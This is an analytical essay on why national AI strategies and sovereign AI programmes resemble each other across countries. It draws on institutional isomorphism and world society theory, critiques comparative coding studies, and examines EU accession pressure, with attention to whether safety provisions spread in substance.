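# Why national AI strategies converge, and whether safety provisions spread with them

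## National AI strategies and the theory of how policies spread

A national AI strategy is a government document that is devoted to artificial intelligence (AI) and covers the whole country. It sets out what the government wants from the technology and how it plans to get it, and may have a title such as "action plan" or "policy framework". Canada published what most observers regard as the first in 2017. By the end of 2025, 95 countries had one, and many of the documents resemble one another. Sociologists and political scientists studied this kind of resemblance long before national AI strategies existed, for example in school systems and environmental ministries, and they have competing explanations for it.

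### What governments have adopted

Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, reached the figure of 95 by searching 205 UN member and non-member states one by one. They excluded digital strategies in which AI is only one part and plans for a single sector, such as Canada's AI strategy for its federal public service. Other compilers classify some countries differently. Faveri and Bhasin count Mexico and South Africa as having strategies, while Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), lists both as still developing theirs. Faveri and Bhasin list Vietnam's strategy as in progress, but Chatham House, a foreign-affairs institute in London, cites the aims of a Vietnamese AI strategy from 2021. The total is therefore approximate, though a difference of a few countries does not change the overall pattern.

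Faveri and Bhasin sort the contents of national AI strategies into goals, approaches and principles. A typical goal is to build national capacity or to become a leader in AI. The approaches are the means, such as funding research, training specialists, using AI in public services and perhaps drafting regulation. The principles are values the government promises to respect, such as privacy and transparency. In its 2024 strategy, Spain's government offered training grants and pointed to new master's degrees in AI. Jamaica's government, in its strategy of the same year, emphasized teaching citizens digital skills. Governments now revising their early strategies devote more space to compute (the processing power that AI models need), data under national control, and safety.

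These strategies are statements of intent. Stanford HAI warns that its count covers what governments have published, not whether or how well they have carried it out.

China and Finland followed Canada within the year. By the end of 2020, 49 countries had strategies, and by the end of 2022, 68 did. Faveri and Bhasin's final count was 95, with another 30 countries developing a strategy and five more whose governments had called for one. The totals imply steady growth, with about twelve new countries a year up to 2020 and nine or ten a year since.

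A fairly small group of technologically advanced states set the pattern between 2017 and 2019, but in 2024 emerging economies produced more than half of the new strategies, according to Stanford HAI. Recent adopters include Ethiopia, Nigeria, Sri Lanka, Nepal and Costa Rica. Rich countries still publish strategies, but more slowly, and much of their work updates earlier plans. Malta, for instance, revised its strategy to fit the European Union's AI Act. Stanford HAI names "policy diffusion" as one reason for the expansion, along with international cooperation and technical assistance, but mentions it only in passing and doesn't test it.

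Besides publishing strategies, many governments now back sovereign AI programmes, which are projects to build domestic compute, models or data and so reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, keeps an index of these projects. Its report *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts one in January 2023 and 184 in 67 countries by the middle of 2026. Governments launched 41 of them in the first half of 2026, more than in the whole of 2024.

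Many countries back projects, but 40 per cent of those in the index back only one project each, and ten countries account for nearly 40 per cent of all projects. As with strategies, growth has shifted towards poorer countries. In 2023 the index covered 16 governments, most of them wealthy. The ten latest entrants, including Cambodia, Ghana and Paraguay, are all countries that CNAS classes as lower- and middle-income economies. Four-fifths of the new projects in early 2026 concerned infrastructure such as data centres.

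Most "sovereign" model projects whose starting point is publicly known are only partly independent, because they adapt a foreign open-weight model, one that anyone can download and modify. CNAS found that three-fifths of those foreign models are American. About 40 per cent of all model projects start from scratch, but all of these lag far behind the best commercial systems.

Governments give different reasons for all this. Chatham House found national security prominent in Britain and Israel. Vietnam's government wants growth, and Indonesia's wants models that work in the country's own languages. South Korea's lead strategist speaks of escaping the "neo-imperialism" of the technology race between the United States and China. Many of them also worry about the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law that lets the authorities compel US companies to hand over data even when it is stored abroad. Governments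 with different motives often buy much the same thing, so it is hard to infer their motives from what they buy.

### Spreading and growing alike

Policy diffusion occurs when one government's choice changes the chance that another makes the same choice. Policy convergence occurs when policies grow more alike over time, whatever the cause. People often use the terms interchangeably, which causes a lot of confusion.

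Policies diffuse when one government adopts a policy because another has it, and they converge when governments' policies become more alike. Either can happen without the other. If one country has a public supercomputer for AI and its neighbour builds one because of it, the policy has diffused. If the neighbour had never heard of the first machine and built its own because its researchers were queuing for computing time, the two countries have converged without diffusion. Diffusion can also leave countries further apart. If the first country adds four more machines while its neighbour is copying the original one, the count goes from one against none to five against one. Researchers often measure convergence as a fall in the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average), which in this case rises from half a machine to two.

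Elkins and Simmons (2005), in *On Waves, Clusters, and Diffusion*, urged that the word diffusion be used only for a process, rather than an outcome, and only where governments influence one another without coordinating. By that rule, fifty states that sign a treaty and then pass the same law have not taken part in diffusion. Pressure from a lender or a powerful ally is hard to fit within this definition. Gilardi (2012), in *Transnational diffusion*, defined diffusion more broadly, as the effect of the international context, and especially of ideas, norms and policies abroad, on decisions at home. The broader definition is more useful for AI strategies because pressure is one of the explanations that the evidence must be able to test.

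Diffusion is unlikely to make national policies identical, because governments adapt what they borrow. In *Convergence more or less*, Klingler-Vidra and Schleifer (2014) reviewed research across international relations and public policy and reported that full convergence is neither a necessary nor a likely result.

The adoption counts therefore show convergence only in the narrow sense that 95 countries have a strategy document. They do not show that Canada's decision to adopt one made Nigeria's more likely. Faveri and Bhasin make the related point that, without a record of who adopted what and when, an analyst may infer persuasion or pressure when several governments simply reacted to the same thing at the same time.

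### Why organisations come to resemble one another

Many explanations of convergence without coercion go back to a 1983 paper by Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell in the *American Sociological Review*. They wanted to know why organisations in the same field come to resemble one another, which they called isomorphism. Both had studied fields that were once varied and had become uniform. Harrison (2024), in *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, recounts that Powell had worked on American book publishing and DiMaggio on the theatres and concert halls of nineteenth-century New England. The "iron cage" in the 1983 paper's title is the sociologist Max Weber's image for life under rational bureaucracy.

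Competition makes organisations alike when rivalry is fierce and performance decides who survives, because those that differ have closed. DiMaggio and Powell accepted this but studied organisations to which it does not apply, such as museums and public broadcasters, which can perform badly for decades without closing. In a lecture that reuses the paper's title, *The Iron Cage Revisited*, Powell (2023) summarises the argument. Where competitive selection is weak, organisations may still grow alike if they belong to a well-structured field, whose members know of each other and see themselves as doing the same sort of work. At least one of three other conditions must also hold: the organisations answer to common sources of regulation, formal or informal; success in their work is ambiguous or unpredictable; or professions are actively setting the terms of the work, for example through certification.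 Each of these three conditions makes organisations alike through a different mechanism.

Coercive isomorphism is similarity caused by pressure from those an organisation depends on. The pressure need not be an order. At Yale in 1979, Powell watched students go into the bathrooms before job interviews in jeans and loud colours and come out in white shirts and navy jackets. Nobody had issued a dress code, but the recruiters controlled the jobs the students wanted.

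Mimetic isomorphism is the similarity that results when organisations are unsure what works and copy others that seem successful. For example, someone opening a café in an unfamiliar district, not knowing what people there will pay, copies the menu and opening hours of a café that has a queue. That café may have a queue only because there is a bus stop outside, but the newcomer can't tell.

Normative isomorphism is similarity caused by shared professional training, advisers and standards of good practice. For example, two hospitals may keep patient records the same way without copying each other, because their doctors learned the same method at medical school and consider any other careless.

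In practice the mechanisms overlap. One of the cases behind the theory was WNET, New York's public television station, which lost much of its government funding under the Reagan administration. The station had to avoid upsetting its critics in Washington, which is coercive pressure. Its future was also uncertain, and uncertain organisations copy others. Staff in the industry moved between employers and took their habits with them. WNET also hired consultants, who recommended replacing its small, independent departments with a more top-down structure. DiMaggio and Powell compared such firms to Johnny Appleseed, the folk hero who planted apple trees across America, because they spread a handful of models everywhere they go. The station came to look like any other broadcaster, and someone who saw only the new organisation chart could not say which pressure had produced it. The same difficulty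 arises with a strategy document, so one has to find out who paid, who advised, or what the drafters had been reading.

Powell has since listed the objections he would raise if he reviewed the paper today. He concedes that coercive isomorphism sounds a lot like the older idea of resource dependence, in which organisations comply with whoever controls what they need. The paper offers little on cases where the mechanisms conflict. It also doesn't explain how an established practice falls out of use, which matters for any policy whose original champions may lose interest.

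Six years before DiMaggio and Powell, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations adopt many of their formal structures because those structures look proper, which brings support and resources whether or not they do their job. They called the beliefs behind this myths, meaning mainly that everyone takes them for granted and nobody checks them, rather than that they are false. For example, a company's No Smoking signs and safety department protect it from a charge of negligence even if it doesn't enforce the rules. The company also commissions econometric analyses that nobody may read or believe, and when a plan fails, the managers can point to them as proof that they acted prudently.

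The result is often decoupling, a gap between what an organisation formally adopts and what it does, or between what it does and the outcome it promised. Meyer and Rowan thought organisations were more prone to decoupling when their output was hard to appraise. Schools can rely on their good standing in a way that carmakers cannot, because it is much harder to discredit a high-school graduate than a car, which a customer can inspect for faults. Meyer and Rowan put government bureaucracies in the same group as schools, and a ministry responsible for preparing a country for AI is surely an extreme case.

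In their account, adoption for show can still have substance, because the right label can turn an activity into a valued service and win the commitment of the people inside the organization. A safety department that exists to impress insurers still employs safety officers, some of whom will want to do the work.

### From organisations to states

These ideas apply differently to states than to firms. States almost never disappear the way failing firms do. *World Society and the Nation-State* (Meyer, Boli and colleagues, 1997) cites research showing that countries, once sovereign, hardly ever return to being dependencies. Competition may still push governments to act alike, but it rarely works by eliminating the ones that chose badly, and a poor AI strategy will not make a country disappear. No world government regulates states as a state regulates companies, so coercion has to work mostly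 through dependence on a lender, an ally or the country that makes the chips. A state is also made up of many organisations, and one ministry can announce a policy that others ignore, which leaves more room for decoupling than there is in most firms.

Meyer and colleagues also concluded that, in the absence of a world government, a shared culture holds the international system together. International organisations and professionals carry this culture from country to country. It includes a detailed model of a proper state, which has a constitution and the usual ministries, collects standard statistics, and pursues economic growth and the welfare of its citizens. Governments then follow this model while presenting each step as their own sovereign decision. This approach is called world society theory.

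"World Society and the Nation-State" illustrates the theory with a thought experiment. Suppose explorers found an unknown society on an island. Without knowing anything about its history or customs, one could predict that it would soon have a cabinet, a census, a school system, membership of the United Nations and an economic plan.

The division of school years is a real example of how policies spread. In the 1950s statisticians at UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, needed a common format for enrolment figures and settled on six years of primary school followed by two stages of three years each. Over the following decades many countries adopted this reporting convention as policy and rebuilt their school systems to match, generally without asking whether it suited them.

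Meyer and colleagues also point to women's enrolment in universities, which rose quickly everywhere at about the same time. If economic need had driven the rise, it would have happened mainly in developed economies. If local culture had driven it, it would have happened in Western countries and not in Islamic ones. They conclude that only common world forces can explain it. That may be right, but a common force need not be a cultural script, since changes in the demand for educated workers can also reach many countries at once. National AI strategies raise the same problem, because every government watched the same technology arrive.

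The theory is most specific about what happens after a government adopts a policy. It is easier to create a ministry for education than to build schools, and easier to plan for growth than to find the capital and skills that produce it. Meyer and colleagues expect governments that cannot carry out a reform to fall back on planning, and those that cannot manage planning to fall back on general declarations of principle. They note that national planning is especially common in poorer countries. The shift of new AI strategies towards emerging economies fits that expectation, but it fits equally well with poorer countries having come to the technology later.

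Sovereign AI is an odd test of the theory because 67 governments are asserting their independence, and most of the recent projects do so through a data centre. This fits the argument by Meyer and colleagues that even states which openly reject the dominant model pursue much of it anyway, because the model includes the idea of an independent, self-directing nation. Their account is much weaker on who shapes the model. They acknowledge that, for simplicity, their diagram leaves out how states shape world culture in return. That omission matters a great deal for AI, since a handful of governments and companies moved first and had the most to gain from being copied.

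### Where safety comes in

What governments copy from one another includes safety provisions, which are any parts of a strategy, law or programme meant to find or reduce serious harm from AI. A safety provision may be as minor as a paragraph that mentions a risk.

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that evaluates advanced AI models. Governments sometimes rename these bodies (Britain's is now the AI Security Institute), so it is better to identify them by function than by name.

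An evaluation duty is a legal obligation to test an AI model for dangerous abilities or failures, or to let others test it. Lawmakers may limit the duty to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold. According to Stanford HAI's timeline, the European Union's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, with risk assessments for those that pose a systemic risk, and in September California enacted SB 53, which requires large developers to disclose their safety protocols and incident reports.

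The older theories give some reason to expect safety provisions to spread, and some reason to doubt their substance when they do. Meyer and colleagues mention that UNESCO's early efforts to get countries to promote science failed, and that science policy spread only after experts had tied science to national development. Safety provisions might likewise spread fastest where their promoters can present them as part of becoming a modern AI economy. But a government that adopts a safety institute for that reason doesn't particularly need it to find anything, and the result could resemble Meyer and Rowan's company with the unenforced No Smoking sign. Five tests help distinguish substantive provisions from symbolic ones: whether the government has named the provision, whether it has given it a mandate, whether it has funded it, whether anyone uses it, and whether its use ever changes a decision.

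Two questions remain, to be answered with evidence of what governments have written, funded, staffed, enacted and used. Why are so many national AI strategies and sovereign AI programmes so similar? And where safety provisions have spread with them, have they spread in substance or only in name?

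## How alike the strategies have become

National AI strategies tend to cover similar topics. Some researchers conclude that governments are settling on a common idea of what an AI policy should contain. Others think the similarity is superficial, because governments that cover the same topics still choose different policy instruments and set different priorities. Both views have good evidence, and much of the disagreement comes from how people measure similarity.

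### What most strategies contain

Faveri and Bhasin made the broadest recent comparison. It covers 74 national documents and three regional strategies, from the European Union, the African Union and the Nordic-Baltic countries. A government that updated its strategy can appear more than once among the 74.

They read the strategies and built a codebook from the ideas that recurred, rather than starting from a checklist. It had broad codes, such as support for national AI research, and narrower ones beneath them, such as training more graduate students. Then they reread every strategy, copied each passage that fitted a code into a spreadsheet, and scored each code 1 if it was present and 0 if it was absent. A 1 means only that the strategy mentions the subject, so a government that gives ethics one sentence gets the same mark as one that gives it a chapter and a budget.

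Of the 74 documents, 71 support national AI research and 68 include the ethical use of AI among their principles. Building national capacity is a goal in 61, and becoming an AI leader is a goal in 59. Only 23 set human rights as a goal, and only 15 set national security as one. Fewer than 30 encourage public consultation, and fewer than 30 concentrate on legislation and regulation.

Some of the low figures may understate how much attention governments give a topic. The 23 covers human rights only as a goal, and Faveri and Bhasin have a separate code for governments that list rights among their principles. National security may be rare in the strategies because governments cover it in other documents. Canada's government, for instance, deals with military AI in its defence industrial strategy.

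Faveri and Bhasin call the overall pattern "divergence within convergence" because governments adopt the same general language but differ on what to do. The idea goes back to the policy scholars Howlett and Rayner, who in 2006 described European governments that shared goals for managing natural resources but chose quite different means. Regulation is the clearest example in AI strategies. Nearly all the documents endorse ethical AI, but fewer than 30 concentrate on the laws and rules that could require it.

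Faveri and Bhasin also point out that fewer than 35 documents mention human dignity, or diversity and inclusion. They warn of "ethics washing", in which governments use ethical language without acting on it. The missing mentions are weaker evidence of this than the missing regulation, because a government could leave out dignity and diversity and still pass a strict privacy law.

### Matching by presence and by absence

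A little arithmetic makes the counts easier to compare. Suppose that a share p of the documents contains some item, and someone draws two documents at random. The chance that both contain it is p², and the chance that both lack it is (1 − p)². Adding these gives the chance that the two documents match:

p² + (1 − p)²

For research support, p is 71/74, or about 0.96, and the chance of a match is about 0.92.

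| Item | Documents (of 74) | Both contain it | Both lack it | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for research | 71 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.92 |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| Building capacity | 61 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| Becoming an AI leader | 59 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.68 |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| National security as a goal | 15 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

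The chance that two governments match on human rights is 0.57, only slightly above the minimum of 0.5, which occurs when exactly half the documents contain an item.

The score of 0.68 for national security overstates agreement, because 0.64 of it comes from pairs in which neither document has the goal. Two governments that both leave out a subject haven't agreed on it, since one may have covered it in a defence plan while the other never considered it.

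The goal of becoming an AI leader also scores 0.68, because 59 documents include it, the same number that leave out national security. Faveri and Bhasin treat leadership as a case of convergence and national security as a case of divergence, though the documents are equally uniform on both. In effect, they measure how popular an item is. Popularity is reasonable to measure, but an unpopular item isn't necessarily contested, since governments split most evenly over items that about half of them include.

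### Alike from the start, or growing alike

Totals for the whole period cannot show whether the strategies have grown more alike. Faveri and Bhasin describe three ways to look for such a change: researchers can ask whether policies vary less than they did (the degree of convergence), whether the average policy has become stricter or laxer (its direction), or how many jurisdictions the convergence covers (its scope). Scope has grown, from a handful of countries with a strategy to 95.

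The degree of similarity is harder to establish. If p is the share of documents that contain an item, the standard deviation for that item is the square root of p(1 − p), and the chance that two randomly chosen documents both have it or both lack it is 1 − 2p(1 − p). This chance rises as the standard deviation falls. Showing that governments have grown more alike therefore requires values of p for both an early and a later period.

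Faveri and Bhasin instead count the documents containing each code in each year, and conclude that convergence has accelerated since 2020. These counts depend heavily on how many documents came out that year. The sample has 18 documents from 2019, five from 2022 and twelve from 2024, so the count for a code that every government used would fall sharply after 2019 and then rise again. Faveri and Bhasin acknowledge the problem but decided against percentages because some years have so few documents. In 2022, for example, one government's document would change the percentage by 20 points.

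The study reports notable increases after 2020 in mentions of reliability and explainability (whether people can find out why a system gave the answer it did). The sample has 35 documents up to 2020 and 39 after it, and four extra documents can't account for much of a rise. The goals of building capacity and becoming a leader, by contrast, are present in every year from 2017, so governments may have started out alike on those goals and stayed that way.

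The sample also leaves out strategies with no English text. Faveri and Bhasin report excluding 11, although their list of countries marks 20 as being in other languages. A ministry that publishes an English version is writing partly for foreign readers and may use internationally familiar phrases. If so, the exclusion makes the world's strategies look more alike than they are.

The codebook has no broad category for AI safety, only three narrow codes that combine safety with security, responsibility or ethical risk. The counts therefore cannot show whether safety provisions have spread along with research funding and ethics. Faveri and Bhasin suggest that future coders add AI safety frameworks.

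### Regional strategies and the order of dates

Faveri and Bhasin also looked for what they call vertical convergence, or similarity between a regional body's strategy and those of its member states. They found most of it in Africa. African governments and the African Union emphasise many of the same things, including growth, education, research, ethical use and data protection, and only two goals in the national documents are missing from the continental one. Kenya's 2025 strategy, for example, aims to make the country Africa's leading AI hub, which fits the Union's ambitions. Faveri and Bhasin infer that the continental strategy has been an effective template, perhaps because many African governments have few AI policy specialists and draw on the regional text instead.

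The dates only partly support the idea that African governments copied the African Union's strategy, which the Union endorsed in July 2024. Mauritius published a national strategy in 2018, Egypt in 2021 and Rwanda in 2023, all too early to have copied it. The Union's drafters may have borrowed from these strategies, or they may all have drawn on the same sources. Kenya's strategy and Egypt's second one, both from 2025, came late enough to have copied the Union's. Nigeria's and Zambia's are from 2024, so the year alone doesn't show whether they came before or after it.

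Faveri and Bhasin also lack a baseline, because they compare each regional strategy only with documents from its own region. Since 71 of 74 documents worldwide support research, African national strategies would match the African Union's strategy on research even if their writers had never read it. A better test would be whether Kenya's strategy is closer to the African Union's than Jamaica's is.

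The strategies are similar as texts, but the similarity may not extend to how countries carry them out. *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (Onunwa and Shehu, 2025) reviewed twenty African countries and found that more than half had published or drafted a strategy, but only a fraction had attached budgets, laws or monitoring.

In the European Union, member states share the European Commission's economic aims, its emphasis on skills and its interest in regulation. The Commission stresses diversity and inclusion more, while member states mention human rights and national security more often. Faveri and Bhasin describe Ireland's 2024 strategy as mirroring the Commission's language about global leadership, but the Commission document in their comparison, the AI Continent Action Plan, dates from 2025. If the Irish government took that language from Brussels, it must have come from something earlier,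 such as the Commission's 2018 plan for coordinating national efforts.

The Nordic-Baltic countries' national strategies only partly match their regional one, even though the countries are close neighbours with long habits of cooperation. The regional and national documents share five goals and ten approaches, but many national goals have no regional counterpart. Faveri and Bhasin attribute this to the regional strategy being abstract, closer to a declaration of values than a plan. That seems right, and it complicates the African result, because a regional document that covers more gives national strategies more to match. Some of the apparent regional influence may therefore reflect how much each regional body wrote down.

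### Same topics, different emphasis

Marking each item as present or absent can hide large differences in emphasis. Two strategies that both cover growth and ethics get identical marks, even if one has forty pages on growth and two on ethics and the other has the reverse.

Antoine and Chalmers, in *How countries write their AI futures*, measured what national AI strategies emphasise. They took the latest main strategy of each of the 56 countries that had one on x.Machina, an online map of AI policies that they founded. They scored each text on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. They used these scores to work out how far each government leans towards ethics and regulation or towards growth and innovation, and how much it stresses practical delivery. A clustering program then grouped countries with similar scores into four types.

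The groups cut across the American, European and Chinese models that countries are often said to follow. The United States is in a growth-oriented group with Britain, Australia, Bangladesh, Brazil and Ethiopia. France and Germany are with Saudi Arabia and South Korea in a group that gives more weight to ethics and regulation, while Italy and Sweden are in the same group as the United States. China is with India, Japan, Singapore and Estonia. The last group consists of Cyprus, Finland, Jamaica, Malawi and the United Arab Emirates, whose strategies contain little on any of the eight themes.

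This is good evidence against the three-model story but weaker evidence against convergence, because a clustering program will sort documents into groups however similar they are.

An earlier paper, *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2023), seems to show more variety. It rated 34 countries high, medium or low on six aspects of their plans, such as data management, governance and target industries. Only three pairs of countries received identical ratings: Belgium and the United Kingdom, France and Serbia, and Sweden and the United Arab Emirates.

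Three identical pairs are weak evidence either way about how alike the strategies are. Two countries match only if they have the same rating on all six aspects, and three possible ratings for each aspect allow 3⁶, or 729, different profiles. Thirty-four countries form 561 pairs, so if the profiles were spread evenly at random, we would expect 561/729 identical pairs, which is less than one. The actual count is higher, but real ratings are not spread evenly, which raises the number expected by chance.

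Denford and colleagues found that every plan they studied included research funding, research across several sectors, school education and higher education. None proposed new business models as a way to develop AI. The similarity that Faveri and Bhasin found in 74 documents was therefore already visible in a smaller, older set. But almost any government with universities would propose these research and education measures without looking abroad, so their presence in every plan is poor evidence of copying.

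### When wording stands in for policy

In *Diffusion of Power and Multiplexed Governance*, Singh, Dua and Shehu used topic modelling, in which a computer finds themes by looking for groups of words that tend to appear together. Each group is a topic, and the program estimates how much of every document belongs to each one. They merged the results of thousands of runs so that no single choice of settings decided the outcome. This produced 18 topics for 53 countries, the European Union and six international organisations.

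In Singh and colleagues' analysis of strategies from 53 countries, Canada, China and the United States each have a topic to themselves. Japan and South Korea share one, and a group of Latin American countries shares another with Spain and Turkey. Singh and colleagues conclude that AI governance has many centres, and that governments outside the great powers are not simply followers. But they also report that countries share concerns about data, liability, start-ups and training. The most widely shared topic is prominent in the strategies of 30 countries. Singh and colleagues describe it as mostly European, though the 30 include Singapore, Saudi Arabia, India and Uganda.

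A topic model detects similarities in vocabulary, which can reflect a government's institutions or language as well as its policies. The American and German topics overlap partly because both countries are federations with national standards agencies. One word that marks the Latin American topic is "axis", from *eje*, which Spanish-speaking governments use for the main strands of a plan. A government that wrote "pillar" instead could have the same policy and score lower on that topic. The Latin American cluster may still be real. If it is, it matters for Faveri and Bhasin's results, because they list Argentina, Chile, Colombia and Uruguay among the countries with strategies only in Spanish.

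Schoch (2026), in *No Fate But What We Make*, compared the vocabulary and underlying concepts of 37 documents from the United States, the European Union, China and international organisations, dating from 2016 to 2024. The concepts grew closer, particularly on safety, ethical principles and the need for standards, but the vocabularies stayed distinct, with risk management prominent in American and European documents and leadership in innovation prominent in Chinese ones. Schoch calls this pattern "structured divergence".

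His result suggests that the isolation of the United States and China in the topic model is partly a difference of style. According to a close reading of both governments' action plans in Just Security, the two are converging on faster adoption at home, spreading their technology and standards abroad, and managing risks without holding back development. *How National Narratives Drive AI Policy* (2026), however, argues that American, Chinese and European leaders tell such different national stories about AI that their policies clash and cooperation suffers. Both could be true, since two governments with the same aim of setting the world's standards may clash because of it.

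### Shared problems and different instruments

The best evidence that the strategies are only superficially alike comes from a comparison of what governments propose to do. In *Charting the AI Landscape*, Radu (2026) compared the strategies of 25 countries from different regions and income levels on eight dimensions, including public investment, regulation, workforce training and environmental sustainability. She found that the governments were all trying to solve the same broad problems but proposed different sets of solutions.

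Nearly all national AI strategies stress research capacity and computing infrastructure, usually with private partners. They differ much more over how to get businesses to use AI. Some governments plan extensive subsidies, tax credits or rules that steer public purchasing, while others barely mention such measures. A few strategies devote whole sections to the environmental cost of AI, but most ignore it.

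Radu found that only a minority of governments say they want to lead on AI standards, and that most intend to follow existing international ones. In Faveri and Bhasin's much larger sample, 59 of 74 documents include the goal of becoming an AI leader. The samples differ, but many governments seem to want to lead in AI while few want to write its standards, a difference that a count of goals would miss.

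Radu concludes that a "pro-innovation paradigm," in which the state encourages businesses and adopts AI in its own services, still dominates the strategies. Her evidence suggests that governments agree more on the direction of AI policy than on how to pursue it.

### Which document counts as the strategy

A country's classification can change greatly when researchers use a different document or method, as Canada's did. Denford and colleagues rated Canada low on all six of their aspects, including the one that covers ethics, bias, transparency and trust. Antoine and Chalmers, who used each country's latest strategy, put it in the group that gives weight to ethics and regulation. Canada's government published its first strategy in 2017 and updated it in 2022, so the two teams may have read different texts, and they certainly asked different questions about them.

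The classification of the United States also changes. In 2023 Denford and colleagues rated its strategy the most complete of the 34 and described the country as especially concerned with the dangers of AI. Antoine and Chalmers placed it in their growth-oriented group based on the 2025 AI Action Plan. They add that the White House's legislative recommendations of March 2026, a shorter and narrower text, would change its classification again. Some of these changes reflect a real shift in policy, and some come from comparing a broad plan with a list of proposals for Congress.

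Updates, by contrast, can make the whole set of strategies look more uniform even when no two countries have grown more alike. Faveri and Bhasin include a government's original strategy and its later versions as separate documents, and a ministry revising its own text will probably keep much of it.

Using only the latest version of each strategy avoids this problem but mixes documents of very different ages. A French strategy from 2018 and a Kenyan one from 2025 may differ because the two countries want different things, or because AI changed so much in those seven years. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to track how each government's strategy changes over time and see whether the strategies become more alike. Enough governments have now revised their first strategies for this work to begin.

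## The view that dependence on stronger states and lenders makes strategies alike

National AI strategies may look alike because many governments depend on the same few powers and lenders. The European Union controls membership and access to its market, the United States controls exports of the most advanced chips, and lenders control credit. A government that needs any of these has a reason to write the policy the other side wants, whether or not it finds that policy convincing.

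In the strongest form of this explanation, no one has to make threats, because a ministry can guess what a lender would like to read, much as Powell's students guessed what recruiters wanted. Dependence would also explain why governments with very different aims produce similar texts. But if no visible threat is required, almost any similarity could be attributed to dependence, so the evidence has to include a condition set by a lender or stronger state, its date, and a later change in a national document.

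Pressure from stronger states and lenders does not explain the first national AI strategies well. Dozens of countries already had strategies when the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, so the proposal could not have prompted them. Nobody required Canada, China or Finland to publish the first ones. The Commission's 2018 coordinated plan encouraged member states to produce strategies by mid-2019, but governments that missed the date faced no penalty. Pressure could still explain why later governments adopted strategies, or what governments write when they revise them.

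### Membership of the European Union

The EU has the most power over its own members. The AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state without national parliaments passing their own versions. Malta's government revised its strategy to fit the Act.

An EU regulation cannot bind candidate countries until the day they join, yet they must be ready to apply it on that day, and the EU has issued no official guidance on how to prepare (Krivokapić and Muftić, 2026, *Transposing the EU Digital Acquis*). The EU can withhold membership, which has become more valuable to candidates now that the European Commission, for the first time in over a decade, describes enlargement as a realistic possibility for some of them.

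Moldova is the best-documented case. According to Ciobanu, in *#EUexplained. Artificial Intelligence*, the country became a candidate in June 2022 and opened accession talks in June 2024. In October 2024 its economy ministry published a White Paper on AI and data governance that follows EU standards. The government is now preparing a national AI programme for 2026–2030, which is meant to set out how Moldova will incorporate EU AI law into its own. Candidates must align their laws with the EU's before joining, and Moldova came under this requirement before it produced either document.

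The White Paper alone would be weak evidence, because officials may well have started writing it before the talks opened. The planned programme is better evidence because its stated purpose is to meet the AI Act's requirements. But Moldova's government had other influences. It signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in September 2024, and UNESCO supported a report on the country's readiness for AI. Moldova also chose to apply for EU membership, and its government may admire EU law as well as need to adopt it.

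The parts of the AI Act that a government adopts can help show whether it is acting from admiration or need. A government that merely liked the Act could take only the rules that seemed useful at home, while one preparing for EU membership must also create the offices the Act requires. Moldova's approach looks more like preparation for membership. In April 2026 its government set up a council of ministries to coordinate alignment with the Act, and the council's priorities include choosing a national AI authority.

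The number of clauses a country copies from EU law would be a poor measure of EU pressure on it. Krivokapić and Muftić advise Montenegro and Albania, which are close to joining the EU, to pass stand-by laws that take effect on the day of accession. They suggest that Serbia and other countries further from joining adopt selected parts of EU law now. If governments took this advice, EU-style rules would be in force first in the countries furthest from membership.

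Pressure from the EU on candidate countries also does less to spread safety provisions than one might expect. Under the AI Act, the Commission supervises the providers of general-purpose models, including the most advanced ones, and national authorities supervise domestic companies. Krivokapić and Muftić advise candidates against duplicating the Commission's role. A candidate could therefore prepare thoroughly for the AI Act without gaining any ability to evaluate an advanced model.

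The lack of guidance makes coercion harder to distinguish from copying. Candidate countries know that they must comply, but they don't know what a suitable national law looks like before accession, so they may be coerced into passing a law but copy its text from elsewhere.

### Money with conditions

The EU also pays candidates to reform. Under its plan for the Western Balkans, governments can request payment twice a year until 2027. The EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, describes three sets of conditions that the Commission must verify before paying, one of which covers democracy, the rule of law and human rights. The Commission keeps checking after it has paid. According to an official cited in CE Report's *EU links funding to reforms under Western Balkans Growth Plan*, if a reform is later weakened, the Commission may treat that as a reversal of the commitment.

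Moldova has a similar arrangement worth €1.9 billion. According to the timeline on EU4Moldova, an EU information site, the Commission announced €270 million in advance funding in July 2025. The first regular payment, of €18.9 million, came in September, after the Commission found that Moldova had met four reform indicators. That payment was about 1 per cent of the total, so the EU could still withhold most of the money.

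The conditions seem to have some effect. ECDPM, a European think tank on development policy, judges those on Ukraine's funding effective, citing a fourth instalment that the EU paid only in part. It attributes their effectiveness to Ukraine's dependence on the money and to the prospect of membership, which makes compliance easier to defend at home. But the partial payment is evidence about AI policy only if one of the reforms behind it concerned AI. Strict conditions on courts or elections could leave a country's AI strategy unchanged.

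Development banks could use the same method by making a loan or grant depend on a national AI strategy. To show this, a researcher would need to find an agreement that lists the strategy as a condition and a strategy that appeared afterwards. Free advice or a model text from the same bank would not count, because a government can decline it without losing anything.

Weak implementation, such as the unfunded strategies that Onunwa and Shehu found in Africa, does not by itself show this kind of pressure. A government that wrote a strategy only to release a loan would have little reason to fund it, but the same is true of a government that wanted to look modern. A government that was short of money would also leave its strategy unfunded.

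### The Brussels effect

The EU can influence countries that have no prospect of joining. Anu Bradford, a legal scholar, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread through the pull of the European market. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, forecast how far the AI Act, then still a proposal, would have this effect. They distinguished a *de facto* effect, in which companies apply EU rules to products they sell elsewhere, from a *de jure* effect, in which other governments adopt similar rules.

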